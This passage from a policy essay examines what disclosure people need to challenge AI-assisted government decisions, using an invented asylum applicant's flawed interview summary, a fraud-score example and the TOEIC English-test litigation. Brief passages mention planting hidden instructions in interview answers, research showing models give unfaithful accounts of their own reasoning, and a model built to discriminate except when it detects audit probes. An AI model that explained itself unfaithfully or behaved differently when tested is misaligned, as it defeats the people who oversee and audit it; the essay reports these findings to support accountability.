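A judge alone can usually decide whether one blacked-out sentence would identify an informant. *Dun & Bradstreet* sets out a similar procedure under the GDPR, in which the authority or court sees the disputed secret and weighs both sides' interests. An expert is usually better placed to find a faulty calculation. The Houston teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still could not reproduce the scores, so an order for expert access has to cover whatever the expert needs to repeat the calculation.

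A special advocate is most useful when the material contains an accusation that a skilled lawyer can challenge without much technical knowledge. The applicant is the best person to spot a mistake in an interview summary, so none of these compromises is as good as showing them the text.

### Applying the reasons to a prompt and a fraud score

The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt that tells ACS what to include in a summary. A benefits agency might also refuse to publish the weights in its fraud model, and would often have a better case for secrecy.

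Trade secrecy gives the Home Office little justification for withholding a prompt that its own staff or a contractor wrote. The department could publish the prompt while OpenAI kept its model secret. A fraud model that a company sells to many agencies is more likely to contain something worth protecting. But if the model's score largely determined who lost benefits, a court that followed Judge Smith could forbid an agency to rely on it. In *May v Ferndale*, the Canadian prison service had to disclose its scoring matrix.

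The two systems differ more in the risk of gaming. Asylum applicants who knew that the prompt asked for dates and names might mention more of them, which would help officials check a true account. Someone could try to plant a hidden instruction to the model in an interview answer, but it would appear in the transcript. People who knew a fraud model's weights might benefit from changes that take no effort, as in the example of the claim after midnight. The agency can therefore reasonably keep those weights from the public, but it has no such reason to hide its use of age or nationality.

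Investigative secrecy could justify withholding part of the prompt, such as an instruction to look for stories that several applicants might have learned from the same smuggler. The department would then have to admit that its tool did more than summarise. A benefits agency may also need to hide an ongoing fraud inquiry. *Barre* suggests that once the agency refuses a claim, it should explain the method behind any evidence it relies on.

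National security is a weak reason for secrecy in both cases. The prompt applies to asylum interviews in general and need not reveal anything about a suspect, and most benefit fraud has nothing to do with intelligence. The reason would be stronger for a border-screening score that drew on intelligence reports, and the person might then get only a gist.

Withholding a system's output about one person is a separate question from withholding how the system works. As with the British immigration exemption, the summary of an applicant's own interview contains almost nothing that needs protecting. A claimant who learns their fraud score, and which of their answers raised it, learns a little about the model, and a group of claimants could work out more by comparing letters. An agency could reduce that risk by telling people only after it has decided their claims, or by showing the full calculation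 to an expert bound to keep it confidential.

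## What technical disclosure would make a challenge possible

Selam Haile, an invented asylum applicant, described two arrests in her interview. Police took her from a student meeting in March 2021 and held her overnight, and in October 2022 they arrested her at home and held her for nine days. She also sent the Home Office a written statement describing both. A tool like ACS summarised the interview, and the summary's only line about the arrests was "Detained for nine days in October 2022." The official found two arrests in the statement but only one in the summary, and refused the claim because her account was "inconsistent".

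Selam can make some progress without technical disclosure. She has the transcript, and her lawyer can point to the passage where she mentions both arrests, which may be enough to win an appeal. But she will not know how the mistake arose. The information she needs from the Home Office to find out depends on the kind of mistake the tool made.

| Error | How it might look in Selam's case | Disclosure most likely to expose it |
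|---|---|---|
| Invention | The summary includes an arrest she never mentioned | The text of the summary, or a source link that leads to nothing relevant |
| Omission | The March arrest is missing | The text of the summary, read by someone who knows what should be there |
| Distortion | "Held overnight" becomes "questioned by police" | A source link to her own words |
| Wrong input | The transcript has the wrong year because someone misheard her | The recording, and a list of the material the tool received |
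| Bias | Summaries of women's interviews leave out detentions more often than men's | Error rates by group, or tests on matched interviews |

An authority could disclose information at six levels:

- the fact that it uses AI in the case, and at what stage;
- the output itself, before the decision;
- source links;
- the prompt, model version, settings, retrieved documents and edit history;
- error rates by type, language and group, with the sampling method;
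- means to test the tool, such as running it again or giving an independent expert access.

The cost rises roughly in that order, but the benefit to one applicant does not.

### Notice and the summary itself

A useful notice could be two sentences long: "A language model has summarised your interview. The official deciding your claim will have the summary as well as the transcript." Selam would not learn from it that the arrest is missing, but would know there is a summary to ask for.

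If the Home Office sent her the summary before deciding, she could find the mistake in a minute and reply that she had described the other arrest in her answer to question 41. Illingworth (2026) describes catching an AI error in the same way in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. Claude had summarised one of his papers and reported that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory, and he noticed only because he had written the paper.

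If the Home Office showed applicants the summary, many would need an interpreter to read it to them, and the department would have to wait a week or two for replies. Some applicants might also use the opportunity to add to their story. The department could respond by accepting corrections only where the summary differs from the transcript, and treating anything else as new evidence.

The Home Office could later treat an applicant's failure to reply as agreement with the summary. It has used a similar argument against students accused of cheating in English tests. The notice should therefore state that the transcript takes precedence over the summary and that the department will not hold silence against anyone.

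### Links back to the transcript

The ACS pilot had no source links. With them, an official who clicked on "Detained for nine days in October 2022" would see Selam's answer about October. The official could then compare the two wordings and catch a distortion, such as a night in a cell summarised as "questioned by police".

It would not catch the omission, and the official might trust the whole summary more after confirming that one sentence. A display of the full transcript, with every passage the summary drew on shaded, would help. Selam's answers about March 2021 would stand out as a block of unshaded text. Much of any interview would be unshaded too, including greetings and questions about her health, so somebody would still have to read those parts. But an official or lawyer could do that much faster than checking a summary against 50 pages.

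The links can also be wrong. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four search engines that wrote answers with citations and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Newer systems should do better. A simple program can check that a quoted passage exists in the transcript, but deciding whether the passage supports the sentence takes judgement.

### How the software produced the text

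The prompt might explain why the March arrest disappeared. If it told the model to give "the most recent detention", earlier arrests would also have disappeared for everyone else arrested more than once. If it limited the summary to 300 words, long accounts would have lost more than short ones. The edit history could show instead that the official deleted a correct line about March. For a search tool such as APS, the list of retrieved documents matters most, because the tool can accurately summarize an outdated country note.

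Disclosing a prompt can reveal flaws in its instructions. According to the technology news site Techdirt, the prompt that DOGE staff used to pick out American grants told ChatGPT to begin each answer with "Yes" or "No", so the model had no room to answer that a grant's connection with diversity was slight or doubtful. A prompt for summarising interviews is unlikely to contain anything so crude, and most applicants could do little with it. But the Home Office could publish it once for everyone, and lawyers and charities could look for instructions that would cause summaries to leave out important facts.

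A challenge would also need a dated record of changes to the model and the prompt. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service regularly updates and replaces models, so ACS may start behaving differently without the Home Office knowing. Officials' edits can also influence later versions of the prompt. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a specialist's check in May applied to a summary written in November.

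### Why a second run may produce a different summary

Selam's lawyer might ask the Home Office to put the transcript through ACS again. The new summary could well include both arrests, but that would prove very little.

Software that writes with a language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a summary has 20 places where the most likely word has a probability of 90%. The chance that a run uses the most likely word in all 20 places is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Most runs will therefore use a less likely word somewhere, and a different word early in a sentence can change the rest of it.

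Developers can set the software to always choose the most likely word, but its answers may still vary. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same question to one model 1,000 times this way and received 80 different answers. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely. The company made all 1,000 answers identical by rewriting part of the software, but an authority that rents its model from a supplier cannot do this itself.

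A saved copy of the AI tool's summary is the only reliable evidence of what the official read. Running the tool many times is still useful for estimating how often a fault occurs.

Illingworth followed this approach in October 2026, when he ran a reconstructed ACS prompt a hundred times. He sat the mock interview himself, which is a strength because he knew what a good summary should contain. But his prompt was a guess, and he is not a refugee describing persecution through an interpreter. The runs can illustrate how much a summary may vary but can't establish how often ACS makes errors.

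The Home Office has the real prompt and could do the same with real transcripts. If it summarised Selam's transcript a hundred times and the March arrest was missing from 30 summaries, the true rate of omission would probably lie between 22% and 40%. That would be a fault in the system, and it could affect other applicants with two arrests. If the arrest was missing from none of the hundred, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The omission in Selam's summary would then look like a rare chance error, though it would have harmed her just as much.

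### Error rates by type, language and group

A single failure rate combines different kinds of mistakes, which different people need to know about. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group pointed out that the pilot's 9% figure does not show whether the model invented facts or only summarised badly.

Medicine offers a better model. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Pimenta and colleagues had clinicians check AI-written notes of medical consultations sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences, and 44% of these inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, which sells such software, so the rates deserve some caution, but the method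 is sound. An omission can't be seen in the note itself, so a reviewer has to start from the transcript to count it.

A published table might show that summaries leave out a detention in one in ten interviews conducted through an interpreter in Selam's language. This would help her lawyer argue that an official could not reasonably rely on her summary, even though it would not prove that the summary was faulty. It might also persuade a judge to order the department to produce the summary. The figures would be most useful to people who represent many applicants, since bias is usually invisible in any one case.

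Such a table requires much more checking than the Home Office has done. If the true failure rate is about 20%, the department would need to check about 246 randomly chosen summaries per language to measure it to within five percentage points. It checked 203 for all languages together. Covering 20 languages would take nearly 5,000 checks. Assuming each check takes half an hour, that is about 2,500 hours, or roughly one and a half people working full time for a year. A department that uses the tool on thousands of claims can afford this, though the checks would take longer if reviewers read every transcript first.

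The authority would also have to publish its sampling method, which the Home Office has not done for its checks of ACS.

### Testing the tool, and asking it to explain itself

An independent expert with access to ACS could run Selam's transcript through it repeatedly, then swap the order of the two arrests, or change her gender or nationality, and see whether the summaries changed. Rickman used this method to find that one model's summaries understated women's care needs. It is the best way to find bias, but it is also the least practical for one applicant because an expert could easily cost more than the rest of the appeal. A charity or a regulator could commission one test that would serve many people. *Eisai*, in which a drug company won a working copy of the economic model used against it, is a useful precedent, although Eisai had its own economists.

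Asking the model why it left out the March arrest would be simpler, but the model has no record of its earlier calculations to consult. It would probably reply that it had focused on the most recent and serious event, a plausible reason that any outsider could write after reading the transcript and the summary.

Research gives reason to doubt a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

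Methods that explain a model from the outside have limits too. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, make small changes to the input and measure how the output changes to estimate which facts mattered. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but did not when it detected the artificial inputs these methods use. A public body is unlikely to cheat so deliberately, but the experiment shows that these explanations are estimates that may need checking. An applicant should treat a generated reason as a lead, and a court should give it little weight as proof of what happened.

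### Ruth Calder's risk score

A score is easier to test than a summary, because the same inputs normally give the same result. Suppose a fraud model adds up points, and the agency investigates any claim with 50 or more. The table shows what the model recorded about Ruth Calder.

| Input | Recorded | Points | Correct entry | Correct points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account less than six months old | Yes | 20 | Yes | 20 |
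| New address in the past year | Yes | 15 | Yes | 15 |
| Phone number also on another claim | Yes | 30 | No | 0 |
| Total | | 65 | | 35 |

If the agency tells Ruth only that she scored 65, she can do nothing with the number. The list of inputs lets her see that the entry about her phone is wrong. To prove that the mistake mattered, she also needs the weights and the threshold. Without the false entry, she would have scored 35, too low for the agency to select her claim. If the threshold had been 30, the agency would have selected it anyway.

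Agencies sometimes prefer to disclose the smallest change that would have altered the result. For Ruth, that is the age of her bank account. Removing the 20 points for it lowers her score to 45, while removing the 15 points for her address leaves it at 50, still high enough for selection. The agency could truthfully write, "We would not have selected your claim if your account had been open for six months." Ruth could do nothing about the account's age, and the explanation would not reveal the false entry about her phone. Disclosing the smallest change helps people who want to know what to do next time, but a person who suspects an error needs the inputs first.

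Many real models don't simply add points, so Ruth could not do this arithmetic herself. The agency would have to correct the entry and rerun the same version of the model for her. It could do this without revealing the weights, which it may have good reasons to keep from the public.

### Recordings and error rates in the English-test cases

British courts have spent a decade on a dispute of this kind. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama exposed centres where stand-ins took the TOEIC English test for people who needed student visas. According to the APPG on TOEIC, a cross-party group in Parliament, 58,458 students had sat the test in the UK since 2011. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for voices that appeared in more than one test, and two people then listened to them.

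The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2019 that ETS had declared 58% of the tests invalid and another 39% questionable. It also found that the Home Office had begun cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the voice evidence.

Students who said they had taken their own tests faced a problem like Selam's. They knew the result of the analysis, but they did not have the recording or know how often the method was wrong. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Home Office relied on two officials without expertise in voice recognition, and ETS gave no evidence. Solicitors had commissioned a critical report from the voice expert Philip Harrison on behalf of the National Union of Students, and the report appears in Bindmans' *TOEIC Common Documents*. The tribunal held that the officials' evidence was just enough to require an answer from the two students, but that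 it had "multiple frailties" and did not prove they had been dishonest.

Better technical evidence then helped the Home Office. Another voice expert, Peter French, estimated that far fewer than 1% of the matches would be false once trained listeners had checked them. His estimate assumed that the 2% error rate ETS had measured on recordings of a different test also held for TOEIC. Even 1% of the roughly 34,000 invalid results would be about 340 people.

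In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal found the case against the students amply proved after considering both voice recognition evidence and evidence of widespread fraud at the test centres. According to the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions*, the tribunal called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" at showing that the same voice had recurred in a test entry. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Joseph* (2024), the tribunal confirmed that such evidence from ETS calls for a credible explanation, although the Home Office must still prove dishonesty.

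The recording can provide that explanation. If the student's own voice is on it, the accusation should fail. If the voice is someone else's, the student must argue that ETS attached the wrong recording to their name, and the reliability of the voice software is irrelevant to that argument. For this reason, some litigants needed computing experts as well as voice experts. An error rate for one step can therefore leave another step untested. For Selam, a low failure rate for summaries would not help if the tool had received somebody else's transcript.

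Students got access to their recordings late, and the process worked unevenly. According to an Upper Tribunal decision, the Home Office told one student that he could get his recordings by writing to the company's solicitors, and held his lack of evidence against him. After *DK and RK*, the department undertook to tell applicants of their right to obtain the recording, according to Parallel Parliament. But in a more recent Upper Tribunal appeal, it argued that a person's failure to ask for the recording should count against them. That argument is reasonable if the person knew about the recording, could get it easily and had someone to explain why it mattered, but many of the students were by then abroad or without lawyers.

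Two of the three claimants in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) had cleared their names by winning immigration appeals and were suing for damages. The allegations dated back twelve years. According to Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, the High Court held for the first time that the Home Office must respect the immigration tribunal's findings in such a claim.

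### A right to test the system

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that an explanation is of little use to people who cannot check it. It proposes *evidentiary rights*, which would let people verify that the system used the correct data, compare their treatment with that of others, and test how changing the inputs changes the result. People could get this evidence without a decade of litigation.

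The testing right would let a person submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same version of the model within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. In Stewart's example, a hiring tool scores Maria, 58, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. If it had not kept the version of the model that rejected her, an adjudicator would presume in her favour.

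The proposal also covers tools that only advise an official. If the authority claims that the official reached the same conclusion independently, it must still explain why the tool reacts to something irrelevant, or why it uses the tool at all. This is a good answer to the argument that the software's behaviour doesn't matter when a human is involved in the decision, although it would not by itself prove that the official's decision was wrong.

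Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart acknowledges that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue. It is also weak evidence that access helps people win because one researcher coded every case, and because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. A case could therefore be counted as having access because it was already strong.

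The costs are uncertain. Stewart expects only a small share of people to use the right, judging by how many Americans dispute their credit records, and estimates that the testing service would add less than 10% to the cost of a system. People would probably need help designing 50 good tests, so Stewart suggests public testing services and a standard set of tests that runs automatically. For fraud detection, where direct access could help cheats, licensed representatives would do the testing. Ruth would depend on a representative to test her risk score.

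The scheme works much better for scores than for summaries, because a summary has no number to compare and its wording changes from run to run. If Selam used 25 of her 50 attempts on her real transcript and 25 on a version with a different nationality, she could reliably detect a rise in the omission rate from 20% to about 56%. She would usually miss a rise from 20% to 30%, which would still be serious across thousands of claims. Regulators could run far larger tests. For summaries, the right would therefore help most if they used it on applicants' behalf.

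### Records that a later reader can use

The other proposal concerns what an authority writes down. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) defines a record of a decision as *sufficient* if it is true and if someone with nothing else to go on, apart from the sources it lists, could use it to explain the decision, judge how much the decision settles, retrace its steps and contest it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. They include what material the decision rested on, who decided, under which rule, which parts nobody can repeat, and where a person can object.

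If an AI contributed, its output would stay on file as evidence, and the record would separately show who adopted it and the rule they applied. In Selam's case, the official would have to list the summary beside the transcript and her statement, and say which of them supported the finding that she was inconsistent. Her lawyer could then trace the mistake in a few minutes. Nobody can reliably regenerate the summary, so the official would have to note this in the record and include the text.

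Like the English courts, Brandes distrusts reasons given after a decision, so the official would have to make the record when issuing the decision.

Requiring these entries does not guarantee that they are useful. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had published under EU law to explain why they had restricted content. Eighteen did not explain in writing why the item broke the rule, and one platform had filled the box for the facts with the French word for "empty". Brandes also made 164 faulty copies of three invented records. An automatic format check caught all 51 copies missing a required section but none of the other 113, which had faults such as blank answers or contradictory dates. Further checks caught those, but Brandes had designed both the faults and the checks. Nobody has yet tested whether people given such a record can challenge a decision more easily.

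Detailed records also take time. If an official spent ten minutes on one, that would use up more than two-fifths of the 23 minutes ACS saved in the pilot. Software could fill in answers such as the model version and the list of documents, but only the official can explain why they disbelieved Selam.

No format can prevent a false record. Brandes rewrote one of the invented records so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and it passed every check. An official who had read only the summary could likewise claim to have considered the full transcript. To expose the false claim, Selam would need a record that the official did not write, such as a reading log from the casework system.
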